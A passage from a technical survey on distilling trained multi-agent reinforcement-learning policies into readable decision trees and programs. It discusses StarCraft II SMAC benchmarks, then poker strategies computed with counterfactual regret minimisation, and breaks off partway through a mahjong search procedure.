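The last row is good evidence that a team's trees need to account for one another, at least when the trees are this small. In another experiment, replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance reduced the mean reward from 11.7 to 3.7.

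The mazes are a narrow test, however. A tree with two leaves can choose between only two actions. It can succeed here because the goal is always in the same corner, which an agent can in principle reach by moving only up and left. Finding the goal during training, when rewards are rare, is much harder than describing the route afterwards. A game like physical deception, where the targets move from one episode to the next, is harder for a small tree. The results outside the mazes are less consistent. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that acts alone, RGMDT's 64-node tree scored 777 with 80,000 training samples. With ten times as many, it scored only 459, while a random forest scored 490.

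RGMDT's small trees can also be harder to read than their size suggests, because every test is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a maze the inputs are mainly two coordinates, so the tests are still easy to follow. One printed tree first checks whether the agent's vertical position is above 0.4652 and then whether its horizontal position is above 0.0125. But a predator has 22 inputs, so even a four-leaf tree has three tests with up to 22 weights each, or up to 66 weights per agent. The comparisons hold the number of leaves equal, but MAVIPER's tests use one input each, so its trees are simpler at the same leaf count. When Chen, Mei and colleagues used single-feature tests in their own method, the reward fell by 38% and the agents no longer completed the task. Much of RGMDT's advantage at very small sizes therefore seems to come from tests that would be hard to read in a game with more inputs.

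## What breaks in StarCraft II battles

Methods that work on simpler tasks, such as cooperative navigation or mazes, can fail almost completely in the battles of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. In the simpler tasks, an agent has only a few inputs and teammates, and it can often correct a wrong move. StarCraft II battles involve many more inputs and teammates, and many mistakes are permanent.

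### From balancing a pole to fighting a battle

Many researchers still test extraction on single-agent tasks with few inputs. In 2026 Ringer and Tokic fitted trees to nine trained networks for tasks such as CartPole, Acrobot and Mountain Car. Before pruning, eight of the nine trees either scored better than their networks or came within about a fifth of the networks' scores.

The StarCraft experiments use a benchmark called SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, it covers only the control of units in a fight and leaves out the rest of the game. A separate agent controls each unit and observes only what is near it. These are the sizes of two simple tasks and three SMAC maps in their standard versions:

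| | CartPole | Lunar Lander | 2s_vs_1sc | 3m | 8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents to copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Inputs per agent | 4 | 8 | 17 | 30 | 80 |
| Actions per agent | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Of the 80 inputs on 8m, four show which directions are open, five describe each of the eight enemies and seven teammates, and one is the unit's own health. *MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists the actions as doing nothing (for dead units only), stopping, moving in one of four directions, and attacking a particular enemy. Each additional enemy therefore adds five inputs and one action.

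The methods described so far are hard to apply at this scale. A tree of depth 6 has at most 63 tests, so on 8m it can't test every input once. When all the enemies are in range, each of eight living marines has 13 actions, so the team has $13^8$, or about 816 million, joint actions. Computing HYDRAVIPER's weight would require searching all of them for every recorded step, unless the engineer divided the team into small groups.

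The inputs are also ambiguous. If all the numbers for an enemy are zero, the enemy is either dead or more than nine units of distance away. An agent with memory can often tell which, because it observed the enemy a moment earlier. The experts in these experiments come from QMIX, an algorithm that normally trains recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. A tree without memory can't fully copy such experts.

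The biggest difference may be that mistakes in a battle are harder to undo. In CartPole, the next push can usually correct a wrong one. In a battle, a side that loses a unit has less firepower from then on. A marine has 45 health points and deals 6 damage per shot. If eight marines all fire at the same enemy, they deal 48 damage and kill it in one volley. Ignoring their own losses, they need eight volleys to kill eight enemies, who fire 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 shots in that time. If each marine fires at a different enemy, no enemy dies until the eighth volley, and the enemies fire 64 shots. If even one of the eight marines chooses the wrong target, the other seven deal only 42 damage and the enemy survives to fire again.

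Most steps in a battle are routine, such as walking towards the enemy or firing at the same target as before. The outcome can depend on a few moments, such as when the team must switch targets or a wounded unit must retreat. These moments are a small share of the data, so a small tree may use all its tests on the routine steps.

### The maps 3m, 2s_vs_1sc and 8m

On 3m, three marines fight three marines, and on 8m, eight fight eight. Marines are identical soldiers who shoot from a distance, so the main skill is concentrating fire. On 2s_vs_1sc, two stalkers fight a spine crawler, a defensive structure that is stronger than either of them. Stalkers have shields that recover when nobody attacks them, so they win by taking turns drawing the crawler's fire.

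A built-in script controls the enemy on all three maps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues put these maps in the benchmark's easiest class, although Liu and colleagues, whose work on fidelity was discussed earlier, describe 2s_vs_1sc and 8m as complex tasks.

There is also evidence that agents can win on the easy maps without observing the battle. In *SMACv2* (2022), policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step did as well on these maps as policies with full observations. Training without observations failed to produce a good policy on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m. The blind policies probably succeed elsewhere because the battles start in almost the same way every time, as *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) illustrates for two SMAC maps.

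A copy that wins on an easy map may have learned little more than a timetable. And if a timetable is enough to win on 8m, a tree that loses there is losing because it has to imitate one particular network using tests on inputs that describe the situation poorly, not because the map demands elaborate reactions.

### FIPE: scoring copies on agreement as well as return

Liu and colleagues object that extraction methods optimise for reward at the expense of agreement with the original agent. VIPER gives little weight to disagreements where little reward is at stake, but each one is an error if the copy is meant to explain the agent. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) goes further, with a tree-fitting method that explicitly maximises reward instead of classification accuracy.

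The criticism applies mainly to small trees, since a copy that always matched the expert would have no loss under VIPER either.

Their method, FIPE (Fidelity-Induced Policy Extraction), subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

$$R_t = U_t(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi^*(a|s) - \hat\pi(a|s)\big)^2$$

$U_t(s)$ is the discounted return from step $t$. The squared term also appears in the objective of EXPLAIN, the method for stored data, where $\eta$ again sets the weight on agreement. If both policies are deterministic and $a$ is the expert's choice, the squared term is 1 when their actions differ and 0 when they match.

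Suppose one copy collects a return of 20 in a battle and disagrees with the expert 60 times, while another collects 18 and disagrees 20 times. If we subtract $\eta = 0.1$ for each disagreement, the scores are 14 and 16, so the second copy is better. With $\eta = 0.02$, they are 18.8 and 17.6, so the first is better. The choice of $\eta$ decides which copy counts as the best, but Liu and colleagues don't report the value they used.

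Because gradient methods don't work directly on ordinary trees, FIPE uses the score only to choose between finished copies:

1. Play games in which the expert chooses some of the actions and the current copy chooses the rest, with the expert's share shrinking over time.
2. Fit one copy to the earlier data and another to the updated data.
3. Estimate both copies' scores, including the penalty, over a fixed number of steps. Keep the new copy if it scores higher, and otherwise keep the old one.
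4. Put the result at the bottom of a ranked library of at most ten copies. In short tests, a copy that beats the one directly above it changes places with it. If the library is over its limit, drop the lowest.
5. After the last round, use the copy at the top.

With the library, the engineer doesn't need to run a long test of every copy at the end, which is the same testing that HYDRAVIPER reduces with its bandit rule. But steps 3 and 4 both rely on short tests, and because a single stray shot can decide a game, the worse copy may well score higher in a short test.

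Liu and colleagues also present a theorem about when a new policy is at least as good as the old one. The condition they derive is that $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, summed over the steps of a game, is zero or less. The value of the policy's own action can't be lower than that of the worst action, so the condition can hold only if all actions are equally good in every situation the policy reaches. They also argue that the penalty doesn't reduce return in the long run, because with enough data the copy converges to the expert. But a small tree can't converge to a network it can't represent. The case for FIPE therefore rests on its experiments.

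### Results on 3m and 8m

Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times from scratch and tested each result in 20 battles. They paired FIPE with three kinds of copy, but used DAgger and VIPER only with trees. The maximum reward per battle is about 20.

| Method and form | 3m: wins | 3m: agreement | 8m: wins | 8m: reward | 8m: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.228 | 11.8 | 0.767 |
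| VIPER, tree | 0.778 | 0.660 | 0.007 | 7.3 | 0.765 |
| FIPE, tree | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.240 | 12.9 | 0.791 |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.643 | 17.1 | 0.774 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.788 | 18.4 | 0.769 |

On 3m, FIPE's tree wins about ten percentage points more often than the other two and agrees with the expert much more, which is good evidence that the method helps on a small map. Liu and colleagues report a clear gain in agreement on 2s_vs_1sc too. VIPER's copies matched the expert's decisions there only about 40% of the time, and the older methods tended to make mistakes they couldn't recover from.

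The advantage nearly disappears on 8m. Over 200 battles, the gap between 0.240 and 0.228 is two or three wins, while chance alone typically shifts each count by about six. The large improvement comes from replacing the tree with nearest neighbours or a support vector machine. Because nobody combined either model with DAgger, the results don't show whether FIPE contributed to their success.

### Why agreement barely predicts winning

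On 8m, all five copies match the expert in 76.5% to 79.1% of decisions, but their win rates range from 0.7% to 78.8%. On 3m, agreement and win rate are more closely related, though VIPER's tree agrees with the expert less often than DAgger's and wins just as often.

One reason is that agreement gives equal weight to harmless and decisive mistakes, as in Bastani and colleagues' constructed game. A copy can match the expert throughout the walk towards the enemy and then fire at the wrong targets. Another reason is that Liu and colleagues' formula averages only over situations the expert encounters, leaving out those a copy reaches through its own mistakes.

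Agreement also scores each agent separately, whereas concentrated fire depends on all of them together. If each of eight marines matched its expert 79% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would match in only about 15% of steps. At 76.5%, the figure is 12%. Most volleys would then include at least one deviation, and the result depends on the kind of deviation. If all eight copies fire at enemy 4 when the experts would have fired at enemy 3, agreement for that step is zero but the enemy still dies. If two of the eight pick some other target, agreement is 75% and the enemy survives. Perhaps the smoother boundaries of the two non-tree forms lead neighbouring marines to choose the same target more often. Liu and colleagues did not measure this, but anyone with the recordings could check by counting how many marines fire at each enemy.

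The battles were also close, which makes the win rate sensitive to small differences. The standard reward gives points for damage, kills and victory, and a win on 8m scores the full 20. If Liu and colleagues used it, their figures imply that FIPE's tree scored about 10.6 on average in the battles it lost, roughly the reward for killing six of the eight enemies. Slightly better targeting could turn many of those defeats into wins. VIPER's tree scored about 7.2 in its defeats, equivalent to four kills, so it was further from winning but still did damage.

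VIPER did much worse than DAgger on 8m. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because VIPER's resampling discards many of the recorded situations and favours ones that resemble each other, so the tree learns little about unusual events. In principle, VIPER's weighting should instead make rare, critical situations more prominent.

The Q-values may be the cause instead, though this is also untested. QMIX trains a value function for each agent and combines them with a second network, requiring only that a higher individual value never lowers the team's value. The individual values therefore rank an agent's actions reliably, but the difference between two of them need not correspond to any amount of reward. VIPER's weights depend on that difference. If the weights came from the individual values, VIPER may have used its few tests on the wrong situations, while DAgger, which has no weights, was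 unaffected.

### What the FIPE experiments leave open

The opponent follows a script, so these win rates don't show how a copy would do against an opponent that adapts to it. Liu and colleagues cite MAVIPER but don't compare FIPE with it. They also don't compare FIPE with IVIPER, the only other method Chen and colleagues knew of that extended VIPER to several agents before HYDRAVIPER. FIPE's objective has no term for teammates, so the failure on 8m could be partly the coordination problem that MAVIPER addresses.

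Liu and colleagues don't report the depth or size of their trees either, so their win rate of 24% is hard to judge. It would be respectable for a tree of depth 4 and disappointing for one with thousands of tests. They acknowledge that their copies can't fully replace the networks and that the form of the copies limits them when there are many inputs. The copies that play best on 8m are also the least clearly readable, so their better play doesn't come with a better explanation of the policy.

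### BET: representative situations and uncertain ones

*BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as FIPE, instead copies a trained network using only a record of its situations and actions. It needs no Q-values, so it suits networks whose value estimates are missing or unreliable.

BET stands for Backbone Extract Tree. The algorithm first sorts the recorded situations by the action the expert took, then divides each action's situations into clusters. The centre of a cluster is a typical situation for that action, which they call a Bone. A new situation goes down the branch of the action whose Bones are closest to it on average:

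$$\text{branch}(s) = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d(s, B_{c,j})$$

Here $B_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th Bone for action $c$, $N$ is the number of Bones per action, and $d$ is a distance. A branch may still contain situations with different actions, so the algorithm clusters them again with new Bones until only one action is left. A reader can so describe every branch as "looks like an attack" or "looks like a retreat", which is impossible with most branches of an ordinary tree. But as with nearest neighbours, the resemblance doesn't show which inputs mattered.

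Liu, Zhao and colleagues also use the distance to flag likely errors. They assume that an agent rarely errs in regions where it always takes the same action, so they mark situations far from any Bone as error-prone. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the marked regions lie along the boundaries between the classes. This is useful for identifying situations where the choice is uncertain, but it would miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently.

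They tested the copies in 200 games per task:

| Policy | 3m: wins | 3m: agreement | 2s_vs_1sc: wins | 2s_vs_1sc: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX expert | 94.2% | | 95.3% | |
| BET | 88.2% | 0.876 | 94.0% | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.5% | 0.856 | 81.1% | 0.901 |
| VIPER | 77.2% | 0.835 | 83.9% | 0.879 |
| DAgger | 75.7% | 0.851 | 79.3% | 0.896 |

BET's copies win 94% as often as the expert on 3m and 99% as often on 2s_vs_1sc. There are no results for 8m, the map where trees had failed.

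VIPER's figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Its win rate on 3m is almost the same in both papers, at 77.2% and 77.8%, but its agreement is 0.835 in one and 0.660 in the other. On 2s_vs_1sc, agreement differs even more, at 0.879 and roughly 0.4. The experts, the amount of data or the way of counting agreement must have changed, so agreement scores from different papers aren't comparable even for the same method and map. The competing methods may also have been weak in the BET experiments. On Lunar Lander, VIPER averaged −71 in those experiments and an ordinary CART tree −310. Elsewhere, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and Hu and colleagues' VIPER tree of depth 6 scored 164.

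On the 2s_vs_1sc map, Liu, Zhao and colleagues inspected game snapshots of the Bones and named four behaviours. The stalkers advance when they see no enemy, surround the spine crawler when they find it, attack, and switch to hit-and-run when their health is low. The copy's choices were least certain between attacking and hit-and-run. That makes sense here, because the timing of this switch decides who takes the damage.

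The copy can also be used to find a small change to a situation that would change the copy's decision. In one printed example, input 22 falls by 0.38 and input 24 rises by 0.32. Neither input is named, so a reader can't tell what would have to happen in the game. The standard observation on this map has only 17 numbers, so the copy must have received additional information. Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't report testing whether such changes also alter the network's decision.

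### MIXRTs: soft trees with a memory

In MIXRTs, Zichuan Liu, Zhu and colleagues train soft trees directly by reinforcement learning, without an expert to imitate, so there is no separate network to explain or to measure the trees' agreement with.

All agents share the same 32 soft trees of depth 3, which take the agent's identity as an additional input. Each test is a weighted sum of the current observation and the trees' outputs from the previous step, which act as a memory. Each leaf holds a single number instead of action probabilities, and a weighted sum of the 32 trees' outputs gives the Q-value of each action.

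A second set of 16 trees is used only in training. It assigns each agent a positive weight, and the team's Q-value is the weighted sum

$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_i W_i\, Q_i$$

A reader can treat $W_i$ as agent $i$'s share of the credit. In one battle between mixed armies, when a front-line fighter died, its weight fell to the lowest in the team and its teammates' weights rose. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also prove that if every agent maximises its own $Q_i$, the team maximises $Q_{tot}$. But their proof treats the weights as fixed, even though the trees compute them partly from the Q-values.

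MIXRTs was competitive on maps that FIPE and BET never attempted. These are average win rates over eight training runs, next to those of recurrent networks trained with VDN, a method that simply adds up the agents' Q-values:

| Map | MIXRTs | Recurrent networks with VDN |
|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| 3s5z (three stalkers and five zealots a side) | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 84.8% | 75.8% |

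The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 14 points. Soft trees can evidently play about as well as networks on these maps. Soft trees without memory, trained separately for each agent, did much worse. This may be because a tree needs some record of the past in these battles, but MIXRTs also differs from them in other ways.

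It is less clear that people can read the result. Every decision depends on 224 weighted sums, seven in each of 32 trees. On 8m, MIXRTs has 37,040 parameters in total and QMIX has 83,663, but most of QMIX's belong to the network that combines the agents' values, which is not needed during play. VDN trains agent networks of the same size as QMIX's but has no combining network, and its total is 32,462 parameters, fewer than MIXRTs.

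Liu, Zhu and colleagues do extract some sensible patterns from individual tests. On 3m, one test puts large weights on an enemy's visibility, a feature of its position and the agent's own health, and high values lead towards attacking that enemy. They also rank the inputs by importance at each step and check the ranking by setting some of them to zero:

| Inputs set to zero | 3m: wins | 5m_vs_6m: wins |
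|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63.4% |
| Least important 10% | 96.8% | 41.8% |
| Most important 10% | 63.8% | 0% |
| Least important 20% | 82.2% | 15.5% |
| Most important 20% | 12.9% | 0% |

The ranking clearly contains information, but on the harder map, removing the lowest-ranked 10% of inputs still eliminates a third of the wins, and removing 20% eliminates three quarters. An explanation that mentions only the top few inputs therefore omits much of what the policy needs. The test is also flawed because zero is a meaningful value in this game. It can indicate that a unit is dead or out of sight, so setting an input to zero may mislead the policy instead of just withholding information.

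Liu, Zhu and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the explanations but showed them only the credit weights, because the number of features was overwhelming for non-experts. No comparable study has asked people to judge the tests in the trees.

### Larger and randomised battles

To remove the predictability of the original maps, SMACv2 randomises starting positions and unit types and uses the game's true sight and attack ranges. On the map terran_5_vs_5, each agent has 82 inputs and 11 actions according to *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is close to the numbers for 8m. The added difficulty comes from variety, because the same agent may control a marine in one battle and a medivac, a healing unit, in the next. A small tree therefore has to divide its tests among several roles.

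As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results on copying a trained network into a readable, playable policy for these randomised maps, the larger SMAC maps, the Google Research Football simulator, or full real-time strategy games. Three recent papers come close. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) includes SMACv2, but it trains an interpretable value model directly. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) generates verbal explanations of agents' decisions in SMAC, but these can't be used to play the game. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* extracts trees from a team of networks with 50 inputs per agent, but it uses a different environment, and the trees are the very large ones described earlier.

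Readable policies that win on difficult maps do exist, however. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra write programs for four maps after reading the game's source code. There was no expert to copy. During play, each unit's program receives the same information as a QMIX agent. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the units' sight range from 9 to 5 without changing the programs:

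| Map | QMIX | Program | Program with shorter sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 69.8% | 100% | 93.3% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.8% | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| corridor | 0% | 99.3% | not tested |

QMIX was trained for only about two million steps, so its scores are not the best that networks can do. But the programs' success on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor can't come from following a fixed schedule of actions, because these are two of the four maps on which blind policies fail.

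The code for 3s5z_vs_3s6z includes memory and target ranking, which small trees lack. A stalker retreats when the nearest enemy zealot, a close-combat unit, is within a distance of 2.8. The program stores the time of the stalker's last shot and extends this distance to 5.7 shortly afterward. Each allied zealot ranks the visible enemy stalkers by distance, health and shields, and targets the first. Because all the zealots use the same ranking rule, they tend to choose the same target without communicating.

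The programs depend heavily on the conditions they were written for, as the last column of the table shows. The program for 8m_vs_9m could not run with a different number of units, because the input length changes. After one revision, made without test games, it won 94.3% of battles with ten marines against eleven, 13.7% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30.

These results show that a short set of rules can win hard battles if it has a memory and can compare units. The trees' failure on 8m therefore doesn't show that the battle is too complex for a readable policy, and the problem may lie in the copying instead. But a program written from the game's source code doesn't explain why a particular QMIX network attacks or retreats, and the StarCraft II evidence on that question still goes no further than battles of eight marines a side.

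## Poker, mahjong and chess

In the StarCraft II battles, agents cannot see distant units, but the scripted enemy does not try to exploit an agent's habits. In poker, opponents try to infer a player's hidden cards from the bets. The best action therefore depends on what the opponent may hold, and good play can require choosing at random, because predictable bets reveal a player's cards. Mahjong combines hidden tiles with an intricate scoring system. Chess has no hidden information, but the legal moves change with every position, so a tree with a fixed list of actions suits it poorly. Readable policies for these games depend heavily on inputs that encode the rules, such as the chance of winning a showdown or the tiles still missing from a scoring hand.

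### Why a poker player has to bluff at random

A small game in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) shows both difficulties. Two players each put 50 cents into the pot and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. Player 1 bets between $0 and $3 in steps of 10 cents, and player 2 calls or folds. If player 2 folds, player 1 takes the pot. Otherwise, the player with the higher card wins the pot and the bets.

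A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium that Ganzfried and Yusuf report for this game, player 1 bluffs with cards 1 and 2, bets nothing with cards 3 to 6, and bets more with each higher card from 7 upwards.

The right amount of bluffing follows from the size of the bet. Someone who calls a bet of $b$ dollars risks $b$ to win $b + 1$. Calling and folding are equally good if player 1 makes this bet $b/(b+1)$ times as often with a bad card as with a good one. The printed strategy fits the formula exactly:

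| Good card | Bet | $b/(b+1)$ | How often player 1 makes the same bet with a bad card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $0.10 | 0.091 | 0.091 with a 1 |
| 8 | $0.30 | 0.231 | 0.231 with a 2 |
| 9 | $0.60 | 0.375 | 0.266 with a 1, 0.109 with a 2 |
| 10 | $1.80 | 0.643 | 0.643 with a 1 |

The best way to play a card depends on which hands each player is likely to hold. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to hold a 1 or a 10, and player 2 always holds a middling card. Player 1 should bet the full $3 with a 10. With a 1, player 1 should bet $3 three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise. If player 1 instead always holds a 5 and player 2 holds a 1 or a 10, player 1 should never bet, because player 2 would fold the 1 and call with the 10.

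An ordinary decision tree can't express "three times in four". With the expert's most common action at each leaf, a tree copied from this expert would bet $3 every time it held a 1. These are player 1's average profits per game in the version with a 1 or a 10, after paying the 50 cents:

| Player 1's play with a 1 | Player 2 keeps to the equilibrium | Player 2 knows player 1's strategy |
|---|---|---|
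| Bluffs three times in four | 37.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Always bluffs | 37.5 cents | 0 |
| Never bluffs | 37.5 cents | 0 |

The flawed copies earn as much as the expert against an equilibrium opponent, who calls a $3 bet a quarter of the time, so their performance ratio against that opponent would be 1. The flaw appears only against an opponent who adapts, which is why poker researchers care about exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can gain.

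Agreement is misleading here too. The tree that always bluffs picks the expert's action in 87.5% of games. A perfect copy that chooses randomly with the same probabilities as the expert would match it in only about 81%, because the two would often bluff in different games. Trees can also store probabilities at their leaves instead of single actions, and for such trees comparing the probabilities makes more sense than comparing the sampled actions.

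### Two rules from 100,000 solved games

A computer can solve any version of this game quickly but a person at the table can't, so Ganzfried and Yusuf wanted rules that a person could memorise and apply to any distribution of hands. They generated 100,000 versions with random distributions, computed an equilibrium for each, and used 80,000 of them to fit and test decision trees. The experts here are therefore exact solutions instead of neural networks.

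The inputs are ten probabilities for each player, giving the chance that the player holds a 1, a 2 or lower, a 3 or lower and so on. The full output has 310 probabilities, one for each of the 31 bets with each of the ten cards. Ganzfried and Yusuf also tried nearest neighbours, which predicted well from a fairly small set of solved games. But a player would have to memorise those games and compare the current one with each of them, and Ganzfried and Yusuf doubted that this would count as understanding.

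They tried ten ways of arranging the data and tree depths from 3 to 20. The tree they interpret has a depth of 4, takes the strength of player 1's card as an extra input, and predicts a single bet. They derived two rules from it:

- **80-20 rule:** If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the hands the opponent may hold, check or make a tiny bet.
- **All-in rule:** If your hand beats 95% of them, and at least 10% of the opponent's possible hands are strong, bet everything.

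The second condition of the all-in rule makes sense because a big bet earns nothing extra unless the opponent has a hand worth calling with. Both rules are easy to remember. The 80-20 rule matches the evenly dealt game well, since players holding a 3 to 8 bet at most 30 cents in that game. The all-in rule is cruder, since a player with a 10 would bet $3 in the same game, while the printed equilibrium bet is $1.80.

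Neither rule covers bluffing, and players couldn't have learned to bluff properly from the tree. Real bets come in steps of 10 cents, so a leaf value such as 2.3597 is an average. In the evenly dealt game, the equilibrium bets with a 1 average about $1.33. A player who actually bet $1.33 with a 1 would reveal the card, because no other card produces that bet, and an observant opponent would always call. Ganzfried and Yusuf recognise that predicting each card's bet separately can give an unbalanced strategy that is easy to exploit. They measured how far the predictions were from the solutions and left exploitability to future work.

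### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Full-sized poker is too large to solve directly. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players receive two private cards each and bet in four rounds, while up to five shared cards appear on the table. The game has more than $10^{161}$ states. The usual way to approximate an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have given better results.

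CFR works with information sets, each of which contains all the game states that a player can't tell apart. For example, a player who has just been dealt the ace and king of spades can't tell which of 1,225 possible hands the opponent holds, so the player's strategy has to be the same for all of them.

In each iteration, the algorithm calculates the value of every action in each information set, given both players' current strategies. An action's regret is its value minus the current strategy's average value in that information set. Suppose a player currently folds, calls and raises equally often, and these actions are worth −3, 2 and 4. The average is 1, so the regrets are −4, 1 and 3.

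The next strategy ignores negative regrets and chooses the other actions in proportion to theirs, so here it would call a quarter of the time and raise three quarters of the time. In general, the accumulated regret for action $a$ in information set $I$ after $T$ iterations is

$$R^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^t_{-i}(I)\,\big[v^t(I,a) - v^t(I)\big]$$

where $v^t(I,a)$ is the action's value, $v^t(I)$ is the value of the current strategy, and $\pi^t_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this information set. That probability leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had deliberately steered towards $I$, hence the word "counterfactual".

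The strategy of any single iteration may be poor, because both players keep reacting to each other. But in a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over all iterations approaches a Nash equilibrium. This average strategy mixes actions, as good poker requires, but it is a table of probabilities too large for anyone to read.

### Decision trees against Slumbot

Bertsimas and Paskov (2022), in *World-class interpretable poker*, fitted decision trees to such a table. Their method has three steps:

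1. Describe every situation with a short list of meaningful numbers.
2. Run CFR on a reduced version of the game for a little over a month.
3. Fit a separate tree for each of the four betting rounds to the resulting average strategy.

The main input is equity, the probability that the hand would beat a random opposing hand once all the cards are out, with ties counting half. Two kings have an equity of 82.5% before any shared cards appear. But equity alone doesn't distinguish a reliable hand from one that will become either very good or worthless. For each later round, Bertsimas and Paskov therefore calculate the equity for every set of shared cards that might come and record ten percentiles of the results. Before the first shared cards, this gives 31 numbers. Four more record how much the opponent has bet in each round, making 35. With one shared card to come, 15 inputs are enough.

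These features also shrink the game, because hands with the same feature values share a strategy. The researchers reduced it further by allowing only a few bet sizes, since betting $141 instead of $142 hardly matters.

The trees copy an expert that has already finished self-play. Unusually, the expert is a table computed from the same features the trees use, so there is no neural network to explain. Comparing the trees with the expert therefore doesn't measure whatever the expert lost by grouping different hands together.

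The third step uses optimal classification trees. CART chooses tests one at a time, which can work badly in deep trees. The optimal method optimises the whole tree at once, so it can choose a test that looks weak by itself but makes later tests more useful. This takes much longer, so Bertsimas and Paskov first fitted a tree to a sixteenth of the data, then used it as the starting point for fitting one to an eighth, and so on.

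They matched several models against Slumbot, a strong program that had won the most recent Annual Computer Poker Competition in this form of poker. Each match lasted 150,000 hands. The scores are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet of $100:

| Model | Result against Slumbot |
|---|---|
| Self-play strategy ("blueprint") | 19.9 ± 5.5 |
| Neural network | 18.4 ± 4.0 |
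| Boosted trees (thousands of trees added together) | 16.1 ± 3.5 |
| Optimal trees | 9.8 ± 4.0 |
| CART trees | −8.9 ± 4.5 |

The optimal and CART trees had the same maximum depth, so the fitting algorithm accounts for the difference between winning and losing. In a direct match, the optimal trees beat the CART trees by 13.5. This matters for the rest of the field because VIPER and many of its successors fit their trees with CART or similar step-by-step algorithms.

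The size of the win over Slumbot is less certain. A score of 9.8 thousandths of a $100 blind is 98 cents per hand, but Bertsimas and Paskov give the margin as $2.60 in their conclusion. The stated uncertainty also seems too small. Each player starts a hand with $20,000, or 200 big blinds. If the players risked everything in one hand per thousand, those hands alone would add an uncertainty of about ±16 thousandths of a blind to an average over 150,000 hands. Bertsimas and Paskov describe no technique for removing luck from the scores, so the true margin could be well above or below 9.8 thousandths. They note that stronger programs than Slumbot existed but were not freely available.

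The four trees are very large. At a depth of 15, each can have up to 32,767 tests, for a total of up to 131,068. The researchers chose this depth as a compromise and concede that the result is not fully interpretable.

Individual branches do make sense. One test in the tree for the first round is whether the 60th percentile of the hand's equity in the final round is above 76.5%. If it is, the agent raises by twice the pot, and otherwise it calls. So among hands that reach this test, the agent raises if at least 40% of the possible shared cards would give it a 76.5% chance of winning.

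Another branch covers hands that would be excellent with good shared cards and poor with mildly bad ones. With these hands, the agent folds if the opponent has bet more than $400 or $1,000, depending on the path, and otherwise bets everything. Bertsimas and Paskov present this as bluffing, but the printed branches give only one action per leaf, so a reader can't learn from them how often to bluff.

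A person would also struggle to apply these rules at the table. Calculating equity after the first three shared cards requires checking 990 opposing hands for each of 1,081 possible pairs of remaining shared cards, or more than a million combinations. Equity against a random hand also differs from the chance of beating an opponent whose large bets suggest better cards, and the trees can correct for this only through the four betting inputs. Bertsimas and Paskov argue that people can improve by studying the trees, but they didn't test this on players.

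### A search procedure for mahjong

Mahjong has four players and far more hidden information. Under the official competition rules (Lu, Li and Li, 2023, *Official International Mahjong*), players hold 13 hidden tiles each and take turns drawing and discarding one. The first to complete a valid hand with a 14th tile wins. Most winning hands consist of four sets and a pair, where a set is either a run of three or several identical tiles. Players can also claim a tile another player has just discarded.

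Chinese Official Mahjong has 81 scoring patterns, and a hand must be worth at least eight points to win. *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) puts the number of information sets at about $10^{121}$. Each set contains about $10^{48}$ states on average, compared with about $10^3$ in heads-up Texas hold'em. Lu, Li and Li consider the game too large for methods based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

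A mahjong tile's value depends on which patterns the player is pursuing, and many may be within reach, so no tile is inherently stronger than another. An ordinary decision tree given only the list of tiles would have to learn these relationships through tests of one feature at a time.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Mxplainer*, built the rules into the copy instead. Their readable form is a search procedure with adjustable weights:

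1. Find up to 64 winning hands that are closest to the current one, counted by the number of missing tiles.
2. Give each of these goals a value, based on how easy it is to complete and how much the player likes its scoring patterns.
3. For each tile in the hand, add up the values of all the goals that don't need it. Multiply the sum by a preference for discarding that tile, and discard the tile with the highest result.

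To decide whether to claim another player's discard, the procedure compares the values with and without the claim. In the published version, the value of a goal $G$ is

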